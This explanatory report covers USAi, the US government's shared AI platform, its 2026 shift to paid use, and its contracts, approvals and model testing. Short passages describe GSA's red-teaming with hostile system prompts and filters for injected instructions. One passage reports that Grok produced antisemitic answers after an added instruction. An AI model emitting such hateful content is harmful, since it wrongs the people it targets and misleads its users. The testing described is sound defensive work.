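# USAi, the US government's shared AI platform, and its change from a free to a paid service

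## What changed in 2026, and when

USAi is a platform that employees of US federal agencies use to access and compare artificial intelligence models from several companies. It is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods, manages buildings and operates shared technology for the rest of the government. Agencies used USAi free of charge from August 2025. Since 1 September 2026, GSA's website has carried a price notice for the platform that doesn't include a figure.

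Within GSA, the Technology Transformation Services is responsible for USAi. The unit is part of the Federal Acquisition Service, GSA's purchasing arm, and builds websites and digital tools for the public and other agencies. It also runs Login.gov, which people use to sign in to government services. It helped GSA's chief data and AI officer set up USAi.

GSA describes USAi as a shared service, meaning that one agency runs it for many others so that they don't each have to build their own. Staff type questions into a chat window, managers follow their agency's use on a console, and an agency's own software can send requests to the models through an API (application programming interface). AI companies commonly charge for such use by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The dates below depend on the government's fiscal year, which is numbered by the calendar year in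 which it ends. Fiscal year 2027 runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027.

### From free trial to price notice

GSA launched USAi on Thursday, 14 August 2025 (Lyskawa, 2025, *GSA Launches Generative AI Platform For Federal Agencies*). In its press release, GSA told agencies that they could experiment with AI and adopt it "at no cost to them". Josh Gruenbaum, the head of the Federal Acquisition Service, presented USAi as a way to find useful tools "prior to making procurement decisions". GSA also announced that USAi was available to all federal agencies that day, but it let them in gradually. In the budget request, GSA counted 15 pilot agencies, with a "substantial list" of others waiting.

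GSA set out the plan to charge in that request, published on 3 April 2026. It listed USAi among the programmes that it would offer "under reimbursable models" in fiscal year 2027, meaning that the agencies using them pay GSA back. GSA wrote that the platform "is expected to transition to a cost-recoverable model", with charges set to cover what the service costs to run. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported the plan, along with a GSA spokesperson's explanation that payments would let the platform meet demand without relying on Congress alone. GSA's description of USAi in the request gave no price, unit of charging or starting date more exact than the year.

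GSA was still working these things out a month later, when Zach Whitman, its chief data scientist and chief AI officer, spoke at a government conference on technology purchasing on 6 May. In an interview in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* (2026), he said his team was talking with agencies "to understand what would a cost model for them look like". He wanted to know what return agencies were getting from the platform and, from that, how large a team GSA would need to support them. In a panel discussion at the same event, he argued that the government should pay for AI according to how much it uses, because the trial had shown a wide gap between heavy and light users.

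Meanwhile the number of users was growing. On 11 June Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, told another conference that more than 25 agencies were using USAi and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026). An agency that joined that summer could expect only a few months of free use, and it had to decide whether to join before the price of continued use was public.

The website then changed on 1 September, according to Dille (2026). GSA had offered USAi at no cost, but now listed the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". Will (2026) reported the same wording a day later in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Neither reporter could get further details from GSA by deadline.

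GSA does not define "platform fee" or "passthrough usage costs" where it describes the price. In the ordinary sense of the words, the platform fee pays for USAi itself, and passthrough usage costs are what the AI companies charge for an agency's use of their models, which GSA bills on to that agency. This reading fits what Whitman said in May, that a support team costs money however much the platform is used, while charges for the models rise with use. The notice gives budget officers little to calculate with, because it includes no amount and does not specify whether the platform fee is charged per agency or per user, or whether it is monthly or yearly.

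### Two official pages that do not quite agree

The price notice appears on *Buy SI*, the purchasing page of GSA's main website. USAi is listed first in a table of products there, with the price formula, "All federal" under eligibility, and a link to the platform's own site. A reader would assume that agencies can order it now.

However, a copy of GSA's *Partnerships* page on the platform's own site, stored on 12 October 2026, has the heading "Coming soon: USAi Shared Service". Under it, GSA announces that the free trial has ended and that it is preparing for "general availability". GSA writes of the price, "Rates are currently being established and will be announced soon."

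The two pages' statements about pricing are compatible, because GSA can know that it will charge a fee plus usage before it knows how large the fee will be. Both pages treat the free period as over, but they differ on whether the paid service exists yet. One explanation is that "All federal" describes who may become a customer, without saying when. GSA has used similar language loosely before. Its launch release described USAi as open to every agency, but almost eight months later there were 15 pilots and a queue.

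The other explanation is that the partnerships text is old. It is undated, unlike the purchasing page, which is dated 25 November 2026. GSA could have written the partnerships text weeks before 12 October and may have replaced it since.

The wording of the partnerships text is weak evidence that it dates from September 2026 or earlier. It still offers an "AI assistant", whereas the USAi home page, in a copy stored on 16 November, offers an "SI assistant". GSA's website now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), and the new label implies no change in the tools. The evidence is weak because agencies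 have switched slowly and unevenly. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some still writing "AI" in December, and GSA itself has left the heading "Available AI Solutions and Pricing" above the table on its "Buy SI" page.

Neither of the later pages gives the missing rate. The November home page lists no price. GSA's update of 25 November repeats the September formula word for word, in a table that gives other prices to the cent, such as $0.47 per agency for Google's Gemini for Government until February 2027. GSA may have quoted figures privately to agencies that asked, but it had published none by that date, almost three months after the notice and eight weeks into the fiscal year.

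### Why "converted in October" is only roughly right

The change is best dated to October 2026, because GSA had assigned the paid model to fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. The trade publication FedScoop was still covering the conversion as news at the end of that month, in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

The notice, however, appeared in September, the last month of fiscal year 2026, and GSA had planned the charge for the following fiscal year. FedScoop itself, writing on 27 October, said pricing was introduced in September. If the partnerships text was current when it was stored, GSA was still setting its rates in mid-October and the paid service had not yet opened.

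GSA has not said when it sent the first bill, whether agencies that used USAi in September owed anything for that month, or whether the pilot agencies kept their access while it settled the rates. Until GSA does, it is safest to say that it posted the pricing structure on 1 September 2026 and that the paid model belongs to the fiscal year that began on 1 October.

### Ryan Palmer's remarks of 27 October

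Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, made the fullest public case for paying in a webinar held by the broadcaster Federal News Network on 27 October. He described what agencies get for joining but, according to FedScoop, "didn't directly address the new pay-for model".

He began by arguing that an agency buying AI on its own can spend months on an authority to operate (the formal decision to accept the security risk of running a system) and on lengthy trials that the next generation of models makes pointless. Isolated pilots with "inconsistent implementation" follow, he said, and many agencies solve the same problems separately. He wanted AI adoption to move faster than this, and recalled that the government's earlier move to cloud computing had taken "decades".

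Palmer's answer was USAi, a "shared government platform and landing zone". He said GSA was handling "most of the boring work", which FedScoop explains as acquisition and testing, so that an agency's team "can just rapidly turn the key" and start. FedScoop writes that GSA takes care of "all" such issues, but Palmer's "most" is the better guide for an agency planning its staff time.

Through OneGov, a programme begun in April 2025, GSA negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government at once. Palmer spoke of "passing on those OneGov savings" to customers. FedScoop quotes only those five words on this point, and the statement that GSA remains focused on it despite the new pricing is the reporter's. Palmer connected the goal with a move from several small pilots to broader "operational use". The report of his talk doesn't include a percentage, a date, or a list of the companies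 whose discounts would count.

This is an aim stated by one official, whose job is to design the system, and it does not include a price. Even if GSA carried it out in full, the discounts would lower only what an agency pays for the models. The platform fee is separate, and Palmer is not on record as mentioning it.

(US)AI, the Maryland company described in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026), sells its own software and has no connection with USAi. The similar names can mislead anyone searching for news of USAi's dealings with OneGov that month.

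## What agencies get from the platform

Whitman told MeriTalk (2026) in May that many agencies buy computing from only one or two of the largest cloud companies, which limits the models they can use. USAi gives them baseline access to the leading companies' models, along with GSA's evaluations of those models and records of how staff use them. He said USAi was not an "end-all, be-all" and did not compete directly with industry.

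GSA has also described USAi less modestly, as a "trusted, scalable alternative to commercial solutions", in *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, an account of the young technologists who helped build it. Both descriptions are partly right. USAi is a customer of the companies that own the models, but those companies also sell chat products with their own management tools, and an agency that has USAi needs those products less.

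According to the same account, USAi has three parts because of what GSA learned from its early prototypes. Employees wanted something they could converse with and also needed an API to build AI into their work, and managers needed to see how their organisation was using these tools.

### Chat, and the path of a question

An employee signs in with their agency's credentials. At the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the sign-in system passes the employee's name, email address and user ID to USAi, according to FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026). The employee can then choose a model, type a question (the prompt), attach documents and turn on web search.

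The chat tool adds standing instructions, known as system prompts, to what an employee types. GSA publishes some of them in its *API Documentation*. They tell the model that it works for a government agency, that it should ask for details when a request is unclear, and that it must not recommend particular companies or political views. One matters to employees who use the tool to look up rules, because it tells the model that it is "not an expert in government policies", procurement or law, and should give only general guidance and refer people to the proper material.

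The request then goes to a copy of the model running in a commercial cloud. Microsoft's Azure appears to host the OpenAI and xAI models, since GSA applies Azure's content filter to them. GSA also mentions Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as hosts. The answer returns to the chat window, where the employee can rate it with a thumbs up or down and add a comment.

GSA's own staff also use USAi, and *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) sorts their uses into tiers. The first tier is work done through the chatbot. New employees ask it about GSA's policies, IT procedures and benefits, which should reduce calls to the help desk. Others use it to draft documents, summarise meeting notes, write first versions of code and find policy guidance. The plan covers intended uses as well as existing ones, and doesn't report how much time any of them had saved.

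### The API, for an agency's own software

To use the API, an agency needs a key, a secret code that identifies the caller. Its program sends the key, the name of a model and the text to process, and can set a maximum length for the answer. In an example from GSA's documentation, the program instructs a Gemini model to speak only like a pirate and then sends a greeting. The reply contains a one-line pirate greeting and the number of tokens sent (14) and returned (15).

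The API can also turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. A program can compare these lists to search a large collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then send only those passages to a model.

Whitman puts this kind of work in his second tier. His examples include drafting procurement language, market research summaries and acquisition strategies, and finding and correcting errors in large administrative datasets. For the datasets, a program would send batches of records and get back suspected errors and proposed corrections. He also lists chains of tasks, in which software gathers the relevant regulations, checks the inputs and makes a recommendation to a contracting officer.

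The API leaves more of the safety work to the agency. It doesn't include the chat tool's standing instructions, and GSA tells developers that their team is "fully responsible for security and safety". Azure's filter checks requests to OpenAI and xAI models for hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and attempts to insert hostile instructions. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds nothing to the providers' own protections. A developer who switches from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one may therefore lose a filter without noticing.

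The platform also limits each API key to three chat requests a second. An agency can cap what each person spends through the API in a week. Once someone reaches the cap, further requests fail until the following Monday.

### What one outside agency planned to do

FHFA's assessment, written in March 2026, is a useful check on GSA's examples because it comes from a customer. The agency expected to test USAi on three kinds of document. These included public comments on proposed rules, which it would analyse, and engineers' reports on the condition of residential properties, which it would examine for the quality of their information.

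The third use was for an FHFA programme that can suspend people and firms from doing business with the companies the agency regulates, after suspected misconduct in mortgage transactions. Staff would use USAi to summarise case files, pick out facts and timelines, and help draft proposed or final suspension papers. This was more delicate than answering questions about employee benefits, because an error could cause someone to lose their livelihood. FHFA limited access to staff who needed the material for their work and gave them general privacy training every year, but no privacy training specific to USAi.

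### The console and the records behind it

In the console, managers can follow their agency's use in real time, run standard tests on several models, compare the answers side by side and export the results, according to Whitman. He wrote that the console captures measures of model performance, safety and bias.

Administrators can produce reports on individual employees, according to a privacy assessment of GSA's own use of USAi (GSA, 2026). The reports cover employees' sign-ins, how much and how often they use the platform, their feedback, their API activity and their costs. GSA keeps the raw prompts and answers for 30 days. It also keeps redacted versions to analyse and improve the product, and the assessment gives no time limit for these. GSA wrote that it does not use the system as an employee surveillance tool.

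Other agencies set their own rules. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, each agency's administrators could see that agency's logs, including prompts and answers, for a limited time before they were automatically deleted. The agency could use the logs for audits, record-keeping or other purposes of its own.

GSA's documents don't make clear what data the AI companies receive. In the trial policy, GSA assured agencies that the vendors behind the models had no access to prompts, responses or uploaded documents. In its June 2026 assessment, GSA listed "AI Service Providers" among the recipients of prompts and responses. They receive this data for processing, and their contracts ban training models on government data. Both statements can be true if the recipients are cloud companies that run the models without giving the developers access to the data. That separation means less for Google,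 which develops Gemini and also owns Vertex AI. The trial has ended and the assessment covers only GSA's own staff, so an agency joining the paid service should ask for the terms in writing.

### Which companies' models are on offer

On 23 November 2026, GSA's documentation listed 27 models from five companies as available through the API. OpenAI and Anthropic had ten each, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Google had three, all from its faster and cheaper Flash line; xAI had three versions of Grok; and Meta had one. GSA tells developers that availability varies between agencies' accounts and that their software should request the current list.

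The selection has changed a good deal since the launch. Washington Technology's *GSA introduces USAi.Gov to streamline AI adoption across government* (2025) named four suppliers at launch. GSA had considered up to six more, including Amazon, Cohere, Mistral AI and xAI. The table compares the launch suppliers with those in a copy of GSA's *API documentation* stored in November 2025, those that Nextgov/FCW named in April 2026, and those in the current documentation.

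| Company | Launch, August 2025 | API, November 2025 | Platform, April 2026 | API, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2 models | Yes | 10 models |
| Google | Yes | Gemini, version not given | Yes | 3 models |
| Meta | Yes | 1 model | Yes | 1 model |
| OpenAI | Yes | None | Yes | 10 models |
| xAI | No | None | Yes | 3 models |
| Amazon | No | None | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | No | None | Yes | None |

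The columns are not fully comparable because the two November lists cover only the API. OpenAI's absence in 2025 may therefore mean that its models were available only in the chat window. The November lists also leave out embedding models, and GSA's current examples of these come from Cohere and Amazon. Even so, the API has clearly grown from a handful of models to a broad selection in a year. GSA says it may remove any model that falls short of its standards and promises to notify users when it does.

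### The removal and return of Anthropic

Anthropic lost its place on the platform in February 2026 after a dispute with the Defense Department. The department wanted the company to drop terms that limited how the military could use its technology, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to FedScoop. President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 27 February GSA announced that it was removing the company from USAi and from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of standing contracts that agencies buy through.

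On 26 March a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily stopped the government from implementing the directive. On 3 April GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and said it was restoring Anthropic's technology to its status before 27 February. It said Anthropic's models would be available in places including its internal tool GSA Chat, the Schedule and unspecified "external facing services". It did not name USAi, but a return to the earlier status would include the platform, and Nextgov/FCW counted Anthropic among USAi's suppliers in April.

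The November documentation lists ten Claude models, which shows that Anthropic came back. The gap lasted five weeks if GSA acted at once both times, but its two statements don't give the days on which agencies lost and regained access. Relations have since improved. A headline beside Will's article of 2 September reported that a judge had ruled the attempts to ban the company unlawful. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that by late October GSA was extending its purchasing agreement with the company.

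GSA argues in the *Federal Citizen Services Fund* chapter of its budget request that USAi "avoids vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on one supplier. The episode partly supports this. All the models on the API accept requests in the same format, so an agency that lost access to Claude could switch to Gemini by changing the model's name in its software. It would still have to repeat its tests, as GSA advises after any change of model, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

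The agency would, however, depend on GSA instead of a supplier. GSA can withdraw a company's models from every agency on the platform with a single decision. It also runs the Schedule, an obvious alternative route to Anthropic, so in February it was able to close both routes on the same day.

The president's directive applied to every agency, including any with its own Anthropic contract, so the gateway was not to blame for the whole disruption. An agency with its own contract might have had more control over how and when it phased out Anthropic's models, but it would still have had to stop using them. For important work on USAi, the sensible precaution is to keep a second company's model tested and ready, and to store prompts and results outside the platform.

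### How many agencies use it

The count of 15 pilot agencies in GSA's April 2026 budget request was probably already out of date. GSA listed the figure among its achievements for fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, although it described the agencies as current users. Growth from 15 to the "more than 25" that Lynch reported on 11 June may therefore have taken longer than the two months between the statements.

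Lynch planned to add 60 agencies by the end of 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026), which would bring the total to at least 85. The plan was ambitious because USAi had taken ten months to reach about 25 agencies while it was free. GSA now had under seven months to add more than twice as many, and it began to advertise a charge during that time. The November copy of GSA's home page for the platform does not give a count of agencies or users, so it cannot be used to check the plan's progress.

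The number of agencies is a poor measure of how much the platform is used, because a large department and a small commission each count as one. The platform may matter most to small agencies. GSA quotes an unnamed small agency in its account of building USAi, saying it could not have had such tools without the platform, though GSA chose the quotation.

It is also unclear whether any agency left when the trial ended. GSA launched USAi as a six-month trial, which would have run out in February 2026, but agencies were still using it for free in June. FHFA's agreement required GSA to delete FHFA's accounts and raw logs and clear its data from the platform within 30 days of the agreement's end, or by July 2026 at the latest. FHFA would keep the work its staff had exported to its own network. The July date doesn't prove that FHFA left, because the two agencies may have renewed the agreement before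 then.

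## The buying, security approval and testing that GSA takes over

An agency that adopts an AI model on its own has about seven jobs. It compares products, signs a contract, checks whether the product has cleared the government's cloud security programme, and formally accepts the remaining security risk. It also reviews what will happen to personal information, tests the model on real work, and monitors its performance and cost. These are roughly the jobs Palmer meant by "boring work". USAi does most of the contracting for an agency and shortens several of the other jobs, but leaves the privacy review largely unchanged.

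| Step | Effect of USAi | What the agency still does |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | Shortened | Defines the task and chooses among the models GSA offers |
| Contract | Mostly removed | Signs an agreement with GSA instead of one with each supplier |
| FedRAMP check | Mostly removed | Confirms that the clouds GSA uses are suitable for its data |
| Authority to operate | Shortened | Reviews GSA's evidence and accepts the risk |
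| Privacy review | Left with the agency | Assesses each use of personal information |
| Trial | Shortened | Tests the models on its own work |
| Monitoring | Divided | Watches its own users, costs and results |

### One agreement instead of several contracts

USAi can reduce the number of cloud contracts an agency needs. When it launched in August 2025, no major AI company had its own clearance from FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, according to FedScoop. The companies relied on cleared cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon. An agency that wanted to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore have needed accounts with two or three cloud companies. GSA already had contracts covering Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not every agency did, Whitman said in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including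 Grok, output hate* (2025).

To join the trial, an agency attended calls and demonstrations and signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA. GSA then set up a dedicated environment for the agency. The paid service will presumably need a fuller agreement, since agencies now pay to use it.

GSA also settled contract terms that agencies find hard to write. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed purchasing officials at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. According to a summary of the audit in GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the officials described a shortage of technical experts, outdated contract language, and uncertainty over who should own data and how to test AI. GAO cited USAi as a good example because its team had written clear terms on data ownership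 and had run reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts.

These savings last only while the agency stays on USAi. In September 2025, GSA did not expect agencies to use the platform long term, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). Whitman thought the market could eventually take over. An agency that tests a model on USAi and then buys it directly still has to arrange a contract and a security approval, but it can wait until it knows which model it wants.

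### How an agency approves a system

Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official accepts its security risks by signing a letter called an authority to operate (ATO). The FinOps Foundation says the process is meant to minimise and manage software risk. The process follows a federal information security law and standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Most of the work is showing that the system has the required controls, which are safeguards such as encryption or a second step at sign-in. The number of controls depends on how much harm a breach could do. A cloud system needs 323 at the moderate level, where the harm would be serious but not catastrophic.

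GSA runs FedRAMP so that agencies don't each have to investigate the same cloud service from scratch. A provider has its service assessed once, and the evidence goes into a package that any agency can consult.

However, FedRAMP cannot accept the risk for an agency. Draft rules that FedRAMP (2026) released for public preview in May, which draw on existing law and White House policy, require each agency to complete its own authorisation before it uses a cloud service in a federal system. The agency must work from the existing package and may not demand extra security unless its head, or the head's delegate, finds a demonstrable need. After authorising the service, the agency must agree a monitoring plan with the provider and read every report on changes that could affect the risk.

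FedRAMP assesses whether the provider built the service securely and runs it securely, while the agency's official must decide whether it is safe enough for particular data, given the agency's settings and staff. For example, the official might approve a chat tool for drafting job advertisements but not for handling files on suspected fraud.

Agencies that run their own software on Cloud.gov, another GSA platform, can reuse its security evidence. According to the *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, an agency first requests the platform's security package, which usually takes three to five business days. It then writes a security plan that sorts the controls into those it inherits from Cloud.gov, those it shares and those it must supply itself. About 155 are inherited and 98 are shared, leaving about 70 for the agency alone. (Elsewhere the guide gives the combined share of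 inherited and shared controls as about 60%, but these counts come to 78%.) An accredited outside assessor tests the agency's part, and the agency's official decides whether to sign the ATO. Most agencies that reuse Cloud.gov's evidence issue the ATO in 6 to 12 weeks.

### What is left to do on USAi

GSA built some of the paperwork for an ATO into USAi, along with access controls and privacy protections. According to GSA's privacy policy for the trial, FedRAMP-authorised cloud companies hosted the models, and FHFA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) lists that cloud environment at the moderate level. Both statements are about the clouds USAi runs on and don't show that USAi itself has been through FedRAMP, so an agency's security team should ask GSA exactly what its package covers.

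GSA itself has to do some of this work for its own staff to use USAi. It runs their version under a separate security and privacy plan, which is part of an ATO package (GSA, 2026). The plan inherits controls from the core platform and from GSA's cloud, sign-in and security monitoring services. Palmer signed the June privacy assessment as the system's owner, so he has first-hand experience of the work that agencies still have to do when they use USAi.

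Using the API takes more work than using the chat window. According to GSA's assessment, any system that sends data to USAi through the API needs its own privacy evaluation, as does any system that stores or analyses exported conversations. GSA's AI oversight committee also reviews new uses. An agency that connects five internal systems to USAi would therefore need five privacy evaluations, even though it could avoid five separate contracts.

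For each of its three planned projects, FHFA named the law that allowed it to hold the information and explained where the personal details came from. It ruled out uploading Social Security numbers in the two projects that used engineers' reports and misconduct files, and noted that people commenting on its rules weren't asked for theirs. GSA could describe the platform's encryption for FHFA, but it couldn't have answered these questions about FHFA's own files and legal powers.

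On its purchasing page, GSA still advises buyers to consult their IT security team about an ATO and to reuse other agencies' approvals where possible. It also tells them to involve their chief information, AI, data, security and privacy officers. The advice is general, but GSA makes no exception for USAi.

### Does USAi save months?

Palmer argues that USAi spares agencies "monthslong" approvals and trials, but FedScoop's account of his talk gives no example of an agency that saved a measured amount of time. No agency appears to have published how long it took to join USAi. GSA's description of the trial lists the stages but not how long they last. FHFA's assessment is dated seven months after the launch, but it doesn't say when FHFA first approached GSA.

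The growth in customers doesn't settle the matter either, because some agencies had to wait to join USAi. Any fair measurement would have to count that wait as a delay.

GSA's other efforts to speed up approvals make the claim harder to assess. In March 2025 it launched FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the manual security paperwork with automated checks. In its budget request, GSA credits 20x with cutting the time for cloud security authorisations from over a year to about five weeks. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritise AI services. As of December, GSA (2025) expected to complete the first three of these prioritised authorisations in January 2026.

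If the five-week figure is right, 20x has removed part of the problem that USAi was supposed to solve. An agency might wait five weeks for FedRAMP if the product it wants is still going through 20x, and has no wait if the product has already cleared it. The agency also needs its own ATO, but a USAi customer needs an approval too. Compared with a direct purchase, USAi could therefore save a few weeks on security approval, rather than the year or more that the old process took.

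The advantage may sometimes be larger. The three AI authorisations expected in January were at FedRAMP's low level, for information whose loss would do limited harm, while FHFA reported that USAi used a moderate-level cloud. An agency with more sensitive data may therefore have had fewer services it could buy directly. An agency that wants to compare several companies' models also needs more contracts and approvals, which USAi bundles. The Cloud.gov figure of 6 to 12 weeks may be an overestimate for staff who only want a chat window, since they aren't installing their own software. It is probably a better guide for an agency that builds a system on the API.

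So a saving of months is plausible for a small agency that has no suitable cloud contract and wants several models, but much less likely for a department that already buys from Microsoft or Google. GSA reminds buyers that they might already have AI through existing tools or cloud platforms, and it offers ready-made deals for several of the same companies' products.

The purchasing officials GAO interviewed also complained that buying takes too long for a technology that changes this fast. Their complaint supports Palmer's description of the problem, but it doesn't show whether his remedy works. GAO recommended that all four agencies, including GSA, require staff to collect and share lessons from AI purchases systematically. GSA could usefully start by recording the number of days from an agency's first call to its first working login.

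### How GSA tests the models

GSA runs three evaluations before it makes a model available, FedScoop reported in September 2025. One tests safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. Another measures how well the model answers questions. The third is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to see how well it resists.

Whitman had explained part of the method to FedScoop a month earlier. Testers run a model without a system prompt, then with one, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to push it towards bad behaviour. Comparing the results helps to separate faults in the model from faults in its instructions. That distinction mattered with xAI's Grok, which had given antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers in July 2025 after someone apparently added an instruction telling it not to avoid certain claims.

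A safety team prepares the results and a safety board considers them. GSA approves models by "family", so Whitman planned to have Grok 3 and Grok 4 evaluated together and then ask the board about both. This is quicker than judging each version separately, and some shortcut may be unavoidable with so many models on the API. But a new version may behave differently from the versions already approved, and Whitman does not say how much testing GSA repeats when a company updates its model.

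FedScoop also found a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF in GSA's public code collection. In a version of the project, it found a guide that covers toxic language and misinformation. GSA's spokespeople didn't answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency was testing for misinformation or using other red-teaming tools.

Testing continues once a model is on the platform. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that USAi shows agencies which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. GSA calculates the scores using NIST controls and commercial tools, although Shive gave no formula. Each agency gets its own copy of the platform, and he said GSA could not see the usage records of other agencies' staff.

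Even with the scores, Shive said, users had an "obligation" not to trust blindly what the market offers, and each agency had to make its own decision about risk. An agency can't base that decision on general tests alone. A model that never produces hate speech and answers exam questions well might still get the order of events wrong when it summarises one of FHFA's misconduct files. FHFA would have to test for that with its own files and staff.

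### What NIST does, and what GSA has published

NIST had no formal role in USAi until 18 March 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a memorandum with GSA, announced in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The center agreed to help develop methods for testing performance, security and usefulness in federal employees' actual work. Shive had talked about NIST controls six months earlier, but any organisation can use those.

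GSA said in its announcement that it expected CAISI to provide tools, as well as advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. The two organisations also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Under this arrangement, NIST advises on how to test models but does not approve them, and GSA still decides which ones to offer on USAi.

In February 2026 Whitman said that GSA owed the public "some transparency" about whether USAi was succeeding, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA planned to release the results of the first six months and was setting up a board of representatives from participating agencies. Once the board was in place, Whitman said, GSA could do "a State of the Union of the USAi". GSA's data covered which tools each agency was adopting, what they were used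 for, how many people took part and how the tools affected their work. Prompts and documents would stay private to each agency.

As of early December 2026, no such report appears to be public, nor do the guidelines and checklists promised in March or GSA's scores for individual models. GSA may well share the scores with agencies on the platform, since Shive described scores that users can see. But an agency deciding whether to pay has no public evidence of how demanding the tests are or how often models fail them. It should ask GSA for the results before dropping any of its own tests.

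### The AI contract clause

While building USAi, GSA was also trying to write standard AI terms for federal contracts. After criticism of an earlier draft and a listening session with interested parties, it published a revised clause in June 2026 as a proposed change to its acquisition regulation. Comments were due by 3 August (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). In July, contractors thought the text had improved but needed more work (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*).

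GSA received more than 75 comments, and many of the objections concerned who should be responsible when the company selling an AI service didn't make the model. The clause contained "flowdown" requirements, which oblige a contractor to impose its own duties on its suppliers. These are awkward for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the publisher may have no relationship with the government and may never see the government's data.

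Nvidia argued that such publishers couldn't meet the requirements, so the clause would shut their models out of government contracts. Its chief external affairs officer wrote that this would be "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia also pointed to a July letter defending open-weight models, which it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open models keep users from depending on one provider.

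Palantir, which offers other firms' models on its platform, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to standards for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no independent authority to make one for the whole government. Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said its members generally couldn't carry out duties such as guaranteeing that a model was politically neutral, stopping its provider from having people review content, or forcing the provider to reveal as much about the model's intermediate steps as GSA wanted. Other commenters found the term "unbiased AI principles" too vague, and some companies warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

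These companies had an obvious interest in lighter duties, and someone still has to be responsible for a model's failures. If neither the publisher nor the platform company accepts that responsibility, it falls to the agency. But the objection about control is strong, because a contractor's promise that a model is neutral has little practical value to the government if the contractor can't inspect or change the model.

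GSA issued a revised clause around 1 October as a deviation, which lets it depart from its existing regulation before formal rulemaking is finished. The new text incorporated some of the public comments and could be used immediately, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave its effective date as 19 October. Both can be right if GSA let its contracting officers adopt the clause early. A few days later, Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. An agency that plans to buy open-weight models through GSA should read the final wording on flowdown before it commits.

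The clause is in force, but the permanent rule is still to come. The clause's effect on USAi is less certain because GSA issued it for new contracts, and the team had already awarded multi-year contracts for the platform by the time GAO reported in April. Those contracts would normally keep their older terms until GSA amends or replaces them. GSA, not the agencies using USAi, signed the contracts with the AI companies, so if a supplier breaks a term on data or testing, an agency will probably have to rely on GSA to enforce it.

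## Why GSA charges: the fund behind USAi

GSA holds the contracts with the AI companies, so it owes them money when other agencies' employees use the models. While USAi was free, GSA paid for the platform from the Federal Citizen Services Fund, an account that receives money from both Congress and other agencies. GSA's request to Congress for this fund rose only slightly for fiscal year 2027, but USAi costs more to run with every agency that joins. By charging, GSA passes the growing part of the cost to the agencies that cause it.

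### Where the fund's money goes

The Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the GSA unit responsible for USAi, also administers the fund. It uses the money for FedRAMP and for public websites such as USA.gov and Data.gov, the government's catalogue of open data. For fiscal year 2027, GSA asked Congress to put $71 million into the fund, a net increase of $1 million.

That sum is not USAi's budget, and GSA gives no dollar figure for USAi in its description of the platform. GSA requested direct appropriations (money voted by Congress) to keep Data.gov and several similar programmes running at their 2026 level. It put USAi in a separate group of programmes whose customers pay. The group also includes the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which about 86 agencies use to manage audits of the organisations they give grants to, and eRulemaking, which helps 196 agencies collect public comments on proposed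 rules.

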